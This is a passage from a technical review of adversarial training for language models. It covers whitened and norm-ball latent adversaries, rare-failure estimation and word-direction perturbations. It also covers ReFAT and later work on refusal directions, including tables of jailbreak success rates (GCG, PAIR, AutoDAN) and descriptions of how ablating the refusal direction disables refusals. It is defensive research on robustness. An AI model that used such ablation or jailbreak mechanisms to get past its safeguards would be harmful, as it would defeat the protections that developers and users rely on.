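Scaling the adversary's limit by the spread of the activations turns the norm ball into an ellipsoid. Along each axis of the ellipsoid, the adversary can move up to ε times the standard deviation of the activations on that axis. With ε = 1, it can move 10 units along an axis with standard deviation 10 but only 0.1 along one with standard deviation 0.1. A norm ball of radius 1 would allow one unit along either axis, which is a tenth of a standard deviation on the first and ten on the second. The method searches in "whitened" coordinates, which are rescaled so that the activations vary equally in every direction.

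In the earlier example, activations vary mainly along 100 of 4,096 directions, and those 100 hold only about 2.4 per cent of a random perturbation's squared length. Now suppose the activations have standard deviation 1 along each of the 100 directions and 0.05 along each of the other 3,996. A random u then gives a δ whose squared length is split between the two groups in a ratio of about 100 to 10 (3,996 × 0.05² ≈ 10), so the 100 main directions hold about 91 per cent of it.

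An optimised perturbation isn't random, so neither percentage predicts what an adversary will find. For small perturbations, the best δ in a norm ball points along w, the gradient of the adversary's objective, which could lie almost entirely within the span of the 100 main axes or almost entirely outside it. The best δ under the whitened limit points along Σw, which multiplies each component of the gradient by the variance on that axis. Whitening therefore discourages unusual directions but still allows them. In the example, a minor axis has 1/400 of the variance of a main one, so the objective must be 400 times as sensitive to the minor axis before the adversary pushes equally far along both.

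Sheshadri and colleagues tried this while making Llama-2 forget the Harry Potter books. They computed the statistics from passages of the books and from versions rewritten with generic names and places, hoping the adversary would work on coherent features related to the books. The table gives MMLU scores and a measure of how familiar the model still seemed with the books, where lower means more thorough forgetting. The headings describe how the researchers tried to bring the knowledge back.

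| Training | MMLU | Questions in Spanish | Jailbreak prompts | Summaries in the prompt | Book text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs, no adversary | 0.456 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Main runs, norm ball | 0.439 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Adapter runs, no adversary | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
| Adapter runs, whitened | 0.440 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.083 |

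The whitened adversary improved forgetting only slightly over its own baseline, while the norm ball improved it a lot. The whitened adversary didn't lower MMLU, which the norm ball reduced by 1.7 points. But the whitened runs also differed from the main runs in using low-rank adapters, small trainable matrices added to the network. Even without an adversary, familiarity with book text was 0.095 in the adapter runs and 0.032 in the main ones, a difference that whitening can't explain. We can therefore learn little about whitening itself from this experiment.

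Casper and colleagues had tried a simpler rescaling, multiplying each neuron's perturbation by that neuron's standard deviation, and found no clear benefit on images or text. But per-neuron scaling ignores correlations. If two neurons have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.99, they nearly always rise and fall together, and their difference is close to constant. Scaling each neuron separately lets the adversary push them apart as easily as it moves them together. Full whitening makes pushing them apart about 14 times harder than moving them together.

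A more basic problem is that whitening steers the search away from directions in which ordinary activations barely vary, although latent adversarial training is meant to find failures that ordinary data doesn't reveal. Suppose a direction stays at zero except on one token in a million, where it reaches 40. Its standard deviation is 0.04, so the adversary needs a u of length 1,000 to switch it on. In a 4,096-dimensional space, an ordinary activation is only about √4,096 = 64 units from the mean in whitened coordinates, so a limit loose enough to allow the switch would allow almost anything else. If the sample contains no triggers at all, the direction may have no measured variance, and then no limit is loose enough to allow the switch.

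### Fitting a probability model to activations

The rare switch looks impossible partly because whitening uses only variances. A fuller statistical model could distinguish a value that is rare from one that never occurs. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, has worked on the closely related problem of estimating how often a model will do something too rare to observe by sampling. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* presents such estimates as an alternative to adversarial training for cases where nobody can produce the input that causes a failure.

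In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two ways to estimate how often a given token would rank first in a small transformer's output. One searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. The other fits a distribution to the model's final activations or output scores and extrapolates to the rare cases where the token ranks first.

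Quadratic logit decomposition, one of the extrapolation methods, whitens the activations and splits each into two parts: a component along a direction that favours the target token, and a perpendicular remainder. It then combines the component from one activation with the remainder from another. Ten thousand activations give 100 million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original activations did. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated, so a combination can fall outside the natural states, as in Grant and colleagues' disc example.

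Searching for inputs gave better estimates overall. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that it often fails for the rarest tokens, because it finds no input that produces them and returns an estimate of zero. An adversary that has to write out the factors of RSA-2048 fails for the same reason. Quadratic logit decomposition avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

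Parulekar and Liu replace the recombination with a step-by-step search. They fit a distribution to whitened activations and draw samples from it. At each step, they discard the samples furthest from producing the target token, copy the rest, and vary the copies while keeping them plausible under the fitted distribution. If they keep a tenth of the samples at each step, eight steps reach an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸.

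The fitted distribution is a Student-t, which gives extreme values more weight than a normal distribution does. In tuning runs, switching to a normal distribution made the loss about five times higher at the median. For the switch that is 1,000 standard deviations from its mean, the normal density is about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ times its peak, while the density of a Student-t with three degrees of freedom and the same variance is about 10⁻¹² times its peak. Neither distribution matches a direction that is either off or fully on, but an adversary limited by the Student-t can still reach the switch's value.

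On models with one to four layers, the new method usually came closer to the true probabilities than quadratic logit decomposition, though its errors varied more from token to token. It still made some large underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu traced mainly to the fitted distribution. The search may also find activations that no sequence of tokens produces, which they regard as a fundamental limitation of working in activation space. The tests used independent random tokens as inputs, so the results may not carry over to real prompts.

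A latent adversary could be limited by a distribution fitted to activations instead of by the length of its perturbation. Wu and Hilton observe that training a model to lower the estimated probability of bad behaviour generalises adversarial training. If that estimate were based on activations, the penalty would be close to Hubinger's product of two probabilities, except that the fitted distribution would replace part of the overseer's role.

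A fitted distribution also differs from whitening because it constrains the resulting activation rather than the size of the change. It can allow a large change if the resulting activation has high density. Under whitening, an activation already far from the mean can move further away. But a high-density activation may still be unrealistic, because the fitted distribution may assign high density to activations that no input produces.

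In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues avoid this problem for a narrower task. They alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers to a fixed prompt more often, then weight each answer by how likely the unaltered model is to give it. The altered activations are used only to generate answers, so they needn't be realistic. But the method requires the prompt, so it can't find an unknown trigger.

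In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argued that methods that examine a model's internals have more promise than those that only test its behaviour. His example was a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives some support for this. Its method tracks how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running any samples, and beats random sampling on wide networks with random weights. Further work might make it useful for training against rare failures. Trained language models are much harder, because training creates dependencies that random weights lack.

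### The baseline in 2026

Recent work on latent adversarial training has mostly kept the length limit and changed other things. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses latent adversarial training as a standard defence for comparison. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains the model to resist a bounded, targeted adversary that pushes it to agree with undesirable statements from personality questionnaires. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) aims to make both the attack and the defence more efficient.

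Sheshadri and colleagues suggested two changes to the attack. The first was to use work on representations and interpretability, such as sparse autoencoders, which they wrote "may help to better parameterize and shape latent space attacks". The second was to use a single perturbation for many prompts, which they thought might be easier to interpret and might better target the main mechanisms behind harmful outputs. Either change could help with rare triggers. If a developer knew that a direction represented something a real input might contain, they could let the adversary move far along it, even if activations rarely varied in that direction on ordinary data.

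## An adversary limited to directions between real words

Researchers working on text classifiers faced a simpler version of the realism problem well before the language model experiments described above, and they also tried to solve it with an interpretable search space. A text model first looks up each word in a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every word in its vocabulary. Casper and colleagues note that embeddings can count as a network's first latent state, so an adversary that perturbs them is a latent adversary at the earliest possible layer. Realism is unusually easy to check at this layer because the table lists every vector that a real word can produce.

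Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed all the embeddings in a text with a single gradient step, limiting only the total length of the change. They acknowledged that the resulting vectors matched no word and that a real attacker presumably couldn't reach the embeddings. They therefore recommended the method only as a regulariser, to make a classifier generalise better, and not as a defence.

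### Choosing weights on word directions

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, wanted perturbations that people could read. Their method treats each word in the text as follows:

1. Take the word's embedding w and find the ten nearest embeddings in the table, w₁ to w₁₀. (The definition allows the whole vocabulary, and the limit of ten saves computation.)
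2. For each neighbour, compute the direction from the word to it, scaled to length one: dₖ = (wₖ − w) / ‖wₖ − w‖.
3. Let the adversary choose only a weight αₖ for each direction, so that the perturbation is r = α₁d₁ + … + α₁₀d₁₀.
4. Limit the length of the list of all the weights in the text to ε. The adversary sets this list to εg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
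5. To read the perturbation, find the neighbour with the largest weight and treat the change as a replacement by that word.

The classifier then trains on the sum of its ordinary loss and its loss on the perturbed text.

Suppose embeddings have three dimensions, and "better" sits at the origin with two neighbours, "worse" at (5, 0, 0) and "best" at (0, 2, 0). Let the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding be (4, −3, 12), which has length 13. With ε = 1, Miyato's adversary moves "better" to (0.31, −0.23, 0.92), mostly along the third axis, where there are no words. Sato's adversary uses only the gradient's components along the directions from "better" to its neighbours, which are 4 for "worse" and −3 for "best". Scaling this pair to length one gives weights of 0.8 and −0.6, so the perturbed vector is (0.8, −0.6, 0). This perturbation has no component along the third axis and can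 be read as "better" changing to "worse".

As in whitening, the step multiplies the gradient by a matrix, but here the matrix is d₁d₁ᵀ + … + d₁₀d₁₀ᵀ, built from the word directions, instead of the covariance matrix. Whitening only discourages unusual directions, whereas this step rules out at least 246 of the embedding space's 256 dimensions, because ten word directions span at most 10.

### What readability cost

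Sato and colleagues tested the method on sentiment (film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, and Amazon reviews of electronics), on topics (Reuters news and Wikipedia pages) and on finding grammatical errors in learners' English. All the models were LSTMs, networks that read text one word at a time. The table gives error rates in per cent, except in the last row, which gives an accuracy score where higher is better.

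| Task | No adversary | Any direction | Word directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05 | 6.12 | 6.08 |
| Electronics reviews | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.24 |
| Reuters topics | 12.01 | 10.93 | 10.07 |
| Wikipedia topics | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Grammatical errors (score) | 39.21 | 42.28 | 42.26 |

Sato and colleagues had expected such a strong restriction to make the classifiers worse. It clearly did so only on the Wikipedia topics, where the result was also worse than with no adversary. The gap on IMDB is about ten of the 25,000 test reviews, so the two methods are effectively tied there. The larger gains on other datasets may partly reflect tuning, because Sato and colleagues used ε = 5 for the unrestricted adversary on every dataset, while Miyato and colleagues had chosen ε separately for each one.

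The restricted adversary's perturbations were much easier to read than the unrestricted adversary's. In a positive review, the restricted adversary pushed "better" towards "worse", while the closest match for one unrestricted perturbation was a change from "practise" to a misspelling of "unfortunately". Sato and colleagues turned some perturbations back into text by replacing the word with the largest perturbation. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" made a classifier label a damning review as positive. They don't report how often such replacements worked.

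The change from "better" to "worse" might make the review negative, but training still treats positive as the correct label. Perturbing an input along a meaningful direction can change the right answer, and maximising the loss favours such perturbations. Developers who perturb deeper layers along interpretable directions will have the same problem whenever the perturbation changes how the model interprets the input.

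### Pointing towards a word without reaching it

In the three-number example, the perturbed vector is 1 unit from "better" and 4.2 units from "worse". The perturbation points roughly towards "worse", but no text would produce the resulting vector. A larger ε doesn't solve this. With ε = 5, the vector moves to (4, −3, 0), which is still 3.2 units from "worse" because the negative weight on "best" pushes it off the line between "better" and "worse". Since every direction has length one, the weights also don't show whether the adversary has stopped short of a word or gone past it.

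So a direction can be readable even though the state it leads to isn't reachable, meaning no input produces it. A rough calculation suggests that Sato and colleagues' perturbations usually fell far short of other words. Miyato and colleagues rescaled the embeddings so that each of the 256 numbers has a variance of one, which puts two randomly chosen words about √512 ≈ 23 units apart. Near neighbours are closer. Sato and colleagues used the same configuration, with ε = 15 for a whole review, and IMDB reviews average 239 words. If the adversary spread its perturbation evenly, the weights for each word would have a combined length of only 15/√239 ≈ 1. In practice it concentrates on a few words, which move further.

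Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, tried to make the perturbations more realistic. They pointed out that Sato's weights can be negative, so the adversary may move a word away from its neighbours as well as towards them. Their method starts with Miyato's unrestricted step and projects each word's perturbation onto the single neighbour direction that fits it best. It also drops the smallest perturbations, which left three quarters of the words in their main experiment unchanged. With ε = 13 in the example, the unrestricted step is (4, −3, 12), and projecting it onto the direction of "worse" gives (4, 0, 0), which is on the line to "worse" but one unit short. With ε = 20, the projected step would overshoot "worse".

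They compared the methods on IMDB and measured realism by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. The language model they used was trained on film reviews.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Perplexity of perturbed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 92.69 | 117.93 (real reviews) |
| Any direction | 93.58 | 122.53 |
| Sato's word directions | 93.58 | 123.86 |
| One neighbour direction, few words | 93.54 | 119.02 |

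Sato's readable perturbations were slightly less realistic by this measure than the unrestricted ones. Barham and Feizi suggest this is because Sato's perturbations were much larger and nothing in Sato's method encourages the adversary to put its weight on only a few neighbours. Their method reduced the gap from real text to 1.09, compared with 4.60 for the unrestricted adversary. It perturbed only a quarter of the words and left about a quarter of the gap, so leaving the other words alone could account for nearly all of the improvement, and they didn't test the projection separately. Even with their method, the perturbed vectors tended to stay closer to the original word than to any other.

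Barham and Feizi concluded that more realistic adversarial examples are better regularisers, mainly because accuracy improved when more words stayed unchanged. The table gives little support for this, since the adversary with the most realistic perturbations had the lowest accuracy of the three, by a small margin.

### Whether reaching a word makes a model more robust

Accuracy on ordinary reviews is a weak test of realism, because a model can generalise better without resisting attacks any better. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that perturbing the input text made models more robust, while perturbing embeddings made them generalise better.

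Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, tested robustness directly, using attacks that replace words with similar ones. They argued that Sato's method and Barham and Feizi's still limit perturbations by length, which fits the positions of real substitutes badly. Their adversary chooses a weighted average of the embeddings of a word and its permitted substitutes:

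v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where every aₖ is at least zero and the aₖ add up to one

This prevents the adversary from moving away from every substitute or overshooting them all. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, v is exactly the embedding of a real word. But an equal mixture of "film" and "movie" matches no word, so Dong and colleagues also penalise the adversary for spreading its weights, as measured by their entropy.

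The penalty distinguishes readable mixtures from reachable words more clearly than the earlier experiments did. On IMDB, training with the penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 61.6 to 75.7 per cent under one attack and from 75.1 to 78.2 per cent under another. A stronger penalty improved accuracy further under the first attack but reduced it under the second, perhaps because the adversary became too weak. When the task was to infer whether one sentence follows from another, the penalty improved accuracy by only one to three points.

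Dong and colleagues gave the defender and the attacker the same list of substitutes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, gave them different lists, since a defender can't control which synonyms an attacker uses. They also tested *Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, which trains on mixtures of a word's embedding with those of its synonyms, and an adversary that takes many gradient steps in any direction. Only the number and size of the steps limit how far this adversary can go. The table gives accuracy on news topics under TextFooler, a word-replacement attack.

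| Training | Defender knows the attacker's list | Defender uses a different list |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 19.1 |
| Weighted averages with a penalty | 39.0 | 28.2 |
| Mixtures of synonyms | 44.9 | 28.7 |
| Many steps in any direction | – | 51.5 |

The last method uses no list, and it beat both word-based methods even when they had the attacker's list, except in one attack on news topics, where the mixtures did slightly better. When the defender's list differed from the attacker's, the last method scored 45.3 per cent on IMDB, against 19.4 for the weighted averages and 28.0 for the mixtures. The word-based methods lost much of their benefit even though the two lists overlapped considerably. For words on both lists, 73 per cent of the defender's synonyms were also in the attacker's list.

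Li and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons had often used very small norm balls. Raising one method's limit from 0.01 to 0.1 increased its accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8 to 43.6 per cent. Some of the apparent advantage of search spaces built from real words may therefore have come from a weak baseline. As in the Llama experiments, a broad, unrealistic search worked well once its limit was large enough.

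The starting point of a perturbation can also make the adversary more realistic. *MixAT* (2025) applies norm-ball perturbations to the embeddings of paraphrased harmful requests as well as plain ones. For the language model Zephyr-7B, at least one of a set of attacks succeeded on 67.5 per cent of test requests after training with perturbed embeddings alone, and on 77.5 per cent after training on paraphrases alone. Combining the two reduced this to 15.0 per cent. The perturbed embeddings still don't match real tokens, but the adversary starts from text that an attacker might send. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly gave their adversary a more realistic starting point when they added approximate reconstructions of the secret strings.

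### Deeper layers have no vocabulary

At the embedding layer, the direction from "better" to "worse" has an obvious meaning and a known endpoint. Directions with both are hard to find deeper in a model, where an activation can depend on all the text so far. Barham and Feizi's vocabulary of 87,008 words allows about 10¹¹⁸⁰ texts of 239 words, too many for anyone to list the activations they produce.

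A developer could instead collect activations from a sample of real texts and let the adversary move from one towards another. Moving the whole way would reach a real activation, but the direction would be hard to interpret because it would mix many differences, such as topic, tone and length. Averaging over many texts, as a difference of means does, can isolate one concept and give a direction that is easier to interpret. However, that direction doesn't end at the activation of any particular text, so the developer doesn't know how far to let the adversary move. A learned dictionary of features could take the place of a vocabulary, though researchers would first have to establish that its entries are correct.

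An activation that occurs on real inputs can still be unrealistic in the wrong context. Replacing a word in the input makes the model recompute everything that depends on it. But if an adversary changes that word's activation at layer 16, earlier layers may already have copied information about the original word to other positions, and that information no longer matches the changed activation.

Allowing a relaxed adversary only perturbations that real text can produce would also defeat its purpose. If every perturbed embedding had to be that of a real word, the adversary would just be editing text, and it couldn't produce a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048.

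## An adversary limited to the refusal direction

For refusal, a difference of means does suggest how far an adversary should move. Harmful and harmless requests sit at different places along the direction that separates them, so the adversary can move a harmful request to where harmless ones usually are. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) trained models against this one perturbation in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. Their method, ReFAT, limits the adversary's search to a single direction at each layer.

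### Finding and removing the direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues proposed that one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Yu and colleagues estimate it at the last token of the user's message, where they take the model to be deciding between refusing and complying:

r = (mean of h over harmful requests) − (mean of h over harmless requests)

Here h is the activation at a given layer, and each layer has its own r. They used 500 harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, and 500 ordinary instructions, such as how to make a cake.

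Let r̂ be r scaled to length one, so that r̂·h measures how far an activation lies along the direction. Ablation replaces that value with m, the average of r̂·h over harmless requests:

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂ + m r̂

Suppose activations have two dimensions, r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and m is 2. A harmful request with activation (5, 5) lies 7 units along r̂. Subtracting 7r̂ leaves (0.8, −0.6), and adding 2r̂ gives (2, 1), which lies 2 units along r̂, like an average harmless request. The component at right angles to r̂ is still (0.8, −0.6).

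The perturbation δ is therefore (m − r̂·h) r̂, and the adversary has nothing left to choose. The size of δ depends on the request, and there is no limit ε for the developer to set.

### Whether real attacks use the same direction

This adversary is arguably realistic, because successful jailbreaks already do something similar. Yu and colleagues took 400 harmful requests and attacked three models with four methods: suffixes optimised by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), rewriting by another model (PAIR), a genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) and handwritten templates. For the attacks that succeeded, they averaged the change in activation from the plain request to its attacked version, then compared this average with −r, the direction from harmful to harmless.

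In all but the earliest layers, the shift was similar to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities well above those for a control direction. The plotted similarities peak at roughly 0.5 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and higher in Gemma-7B. A cosine of 0.5 means that the refusal direction accounts for a quarter of the shift's squared length, so most of the shift is in other directions. The comparison also leaves out failed attacks, which might have moved the activations in the same way.

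Yu and colleagues then tested whether the attacks depend on this part of the shift. They reran the successful attack prompts, but reset each activation's position along r̂ to the average for the original harmful requests. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks on all three models. The reset barely changed the models' scores on MMLU or on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, so it did not work simply by making them refuse everything. The attack prompts therefore seem to contain other signs of harm, which the models act on once the position along r̂ is restored.

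*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found the same pattern with six attacks and four models. Every attack reduced how strongly harmful requests activated the refusal direction, by up to 83 per cent. This is better evidence that the perturbation is realistic than the norm ball or the early word-direction methods had, because it comes from inputs that people and programs have produced. It supports the direction and rough size of the change, but the complete state after ablation may still match no real prompt.

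### Whether ablation is close to the worst case

Yu and colleagues also claim that ablation approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could find, which would make a search unnecessary. To test this, they took requests that a model refused and added unit vectors to its residual stream. For each request, they compared the refusal direction from a given layer with 99 random vectors, ranking all 100 by how much each reduced the model's preference for refusing over complying. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the top.

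Beating random vectors is easy in a space this large. With 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of 1/64, or about 0.016, along any given direction, and the largest among 99 such vectors is about 0.04. If small perturbations act roughly linearly, a vector will usually outrank all 99 once its cosine with the worst-case direction exceeds 0.04, so it could come first with only a twentieth of the worst-case effect. A proper test would compare ablation with a perturbation found by gradient descent, like those in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments.

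As printed, the formulas for this test add the refusal direction instead of removing it. They also define the safety score as the log-probability of refusing divided by the log-probability of complying, a ratio that falls as refusal becomes more likely. These may just be mistakes in the write-up, but they make it uncertain which way to read the result.

### Training against the ablation

ReFAT needs harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Writing L for the negative log-likelihood of the desired answer, the training loss is

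p × L(refusal, with r removed) + (1 − p) × L(refusal) + L(helpful answer)

The first two terms apply to harmful requests and the third to harmless ones. Yu and colleagues set p to 0.5, so half the time the model is trained to refuse with the direction removed and has to learn to recognise harm from whatever information remains. In Llama-3-8B, they remove the direction from layer 8 upwards. The direction is removed only during training, not at deployment.

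The refusal direction r shifts as training changes the weights, so Yu and colleagues recompute it at each layer every four steps, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This recomputation is the only way the adversary in ReFAT adapts, whereas the adversary in latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for a new δ on every prompt.

The method therefore takes little compute. Recomputing the refusal direction takes 64 extra requests every four steps, an average of 16 per step, or half of a 32-request batch. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. The attack rows show the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three automatic judges. R2D2 trains on optimised suffixes, and CAT trains against an adversary that perturbs word embeddings.

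| Measure | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 10.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 27.1 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| Rewriting by a model (PAIR) | 29.9 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| Genetic algorithm (AutoDAN) | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Handwritten templates | 7.1 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
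| Refusal direction ablated | 53.3 | 50.8 | 43.9 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 10.4 |
| MMLU score | 65.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| Forward / backward passes per step | – | 1 / 1 | 2,566 / 6 | 11 / 11 | 11 / 11 | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT's largest advantage is against direct ablation, but that is nearly the perturbation it was trained on. ReFAT and LAT are much closer on attacks that work through the prompt. On average, the four prompt attacks succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time against LAT and 7.8 per cent against ReFAT. LAT did better against optimised suffixes, and ReFAT did better against rewritten requests. One possible reason is that rewriting makes a request look innocent, which is what ablation imitates, while an optimised suffix can exploit any weakness the search finds. On unmodified requests, ReFAT did worse than plain refusal training.

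ReFAT achieved this with about a ninth as many passes through the model as LAT, and it lowered MMLU scores less. If training against one perturbation that needs no search gives roughly the same protection, much of the norm-ball adversary's search was probably for ways to switch off refusal.

However, the comparison has a serious weakness. Yu and colleagues trained the other methods themselves but tested LAT only on the Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, so the ReFAT and LAT models differed in training data and settings as well as in the adversary. Sheshadri and colleagues had also reported much lower success rates for optimised suffixes and rewritten requests, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers run the attacks. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, ReFAT beat the other defences against most attacks, but Yu and colleagues had no LAT model for comparison.

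### Zeroed activations and unfamiliar language

In early trials, Yu and colleagues ablated the direction by setting an activation's position along it to zero, without adding m r̂ back. This noticeably degraded the model. In Llama-3-8B, harmless requests don't average near zero along the refusal direction, so zeroing can put the model in a state that neither harmless nor harmful requests produce. In the two-dimensional example, zeroing gives (0.8, −0.6), whose position along r̂ is 0, compared with 2 for an average harmless request and 7 for the harmful one. In Gemma-2B, harmless requests lie close to zero, which may be why Arditi and colleagues hadn't reported the problem.

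ReFAT's training nevertheless uses the zeroed version, because Yu and colleagues found that the additional step of computing m slowed training without improving the model much. They used the full formula when they attacked the finished models, and the training still protected them. Training on a somewhat unrealistic state therefore helped against a more realistic one, as it did in the norm-ball experiments. Using an interpretable direction wasn't enough to make the perturbation realistic, which was also true of the word directions.

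Some optimised suffixes still worked on the Llama model trained with ReFAT, often by leading it to answer in Italian or in very colloquial English. Yu and colleagues observe that these contexts differ from the standard English instructions they used to compute the refusal direction, and they recommend using more varied instructions. An attack can succeed in a context those instructions don't cover if something other than that direction controls refusal there.

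### How many directions refusal has

ReFAT assumes that one direction per layer captures most of what matters about refusal. Later work suggests this holds for some models and some kinds of requests.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including declining to help with crimes, declining to give professional advice, and replying that a question was incomplete. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them to the activations had much the same effect, making the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal, for example from a moral objection to an expression of confusion.

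Removing directions revealed larger differences. The table gives the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Source of the removed direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety requests | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech requests | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Each of the three rows gives results for removing a single direction, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core, which the mixed examples isolate. They also report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures in the first row. If the table is right, a ReFAT adversary that uses a narrow set of harmful requests may remove too little of the refusal mechanism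 to challenge the model.

The best place to measure the direction also varies between models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines 12 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. No combination of layer and token position passed the usual checks for a refusal direction in all 12 models, and the most reliable combination passed in five. ReFAT partly avoids this problem by removing a separate direction at each of many layers. But *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a successor to ReFAT, called DeepRefusal, and reports a better balance of robustness and ability with one fixed direction than with layer-by-layer or recomputed ones. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the adversary should keep updating the direction.

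Suppressing refusal in larger models may require removing more than one direction. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing a single direction was enough in small Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Coalson and Hong accept that refusal involves several directions but found that removing one was enough to disable it in four other models. They conclude that the remaining directions do not meaningfully compensate for the one removed.

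Their own method trains the model to build that backup. It works in rounds:

1. Search for a direction whose removal makes the current model stop refusing.
2. Add it to the list of directions found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with every direction on the list removed.

The removal step is h′ = h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the listed directions. The model can't satisfy the loss by strengthening an old direction, so it has to use some other part of its activations to refuse. Six attacks had an average success rate of 1.6 per cent against the trained models, which still answered 88.5 per cent of harmless test prompts. The adversary remains interpretable, but its search space now grows as the model changes.

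How concentrated refusal is along one direction seems to depend on the refusals in the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) points out that refusals in safety datasets often begin with the same few words. Training on the same first word pushes the activations for many requests in a similar direction. Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which is close to 1 when vectors lie nearly along one line and higher when they spread out. For the first words, the stable rank is one divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", and 16 if the refusals are divided equally among 16 first words.

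Labunets tested this by training OLMo-2-1B, an open model, to refuse 40 chemistry questions with between 1 and 16 different openings. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the activations, and removing one direction then eliminated fewer refusals. The experiment covered only this 1-billion-parameter model, and Labunets didn't try removing several directions at once. Even so, it suggests that a single refusal direction dominates partly because refusals are formulaic. A ReFAT adversary would then be more realistic for models that refuse in formulaic ways than for models trained to vary their refusals.

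Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that ReFAT's protection is tied to the direction it trained against, because an attacker can estimate a new one from other prompts, layers or token positions. Their defence trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the estimated direction, while further losses preserve its refusals and its ordinary answers. At each layer, training reduces

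(difference between the two group means)² / (sum of the two variances)

where the means and variances are those of the requests' positions along r̂. They retrained ReFAT and LAT, along with four other defences, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their own method ranked first on a combined score. But four of their five attacks alter the model's weights. LAT aims to protect against unforeseen inputs, so a defence could rank low in this comparison and still serve that purpose well.

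### Training activations without an adversary

If attacks already move activations in a consistent way, a developer could train on activations from the attacks themselves. Irpan and colleagues introduced such a method, activation consistency training, in 2025. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested it on models that write out their reasoning before they answer, in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*.

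Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a rewritten version that got past the undefended model. The two texts differ, but both end with the same few formatting tokens, usually about six, just before the model starts to reply. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request, and the model in training reads the rewritten one. The loss is

sum over layers and shared positions of ‖h_trained(rewritten) − h_frozen(plain)‖²

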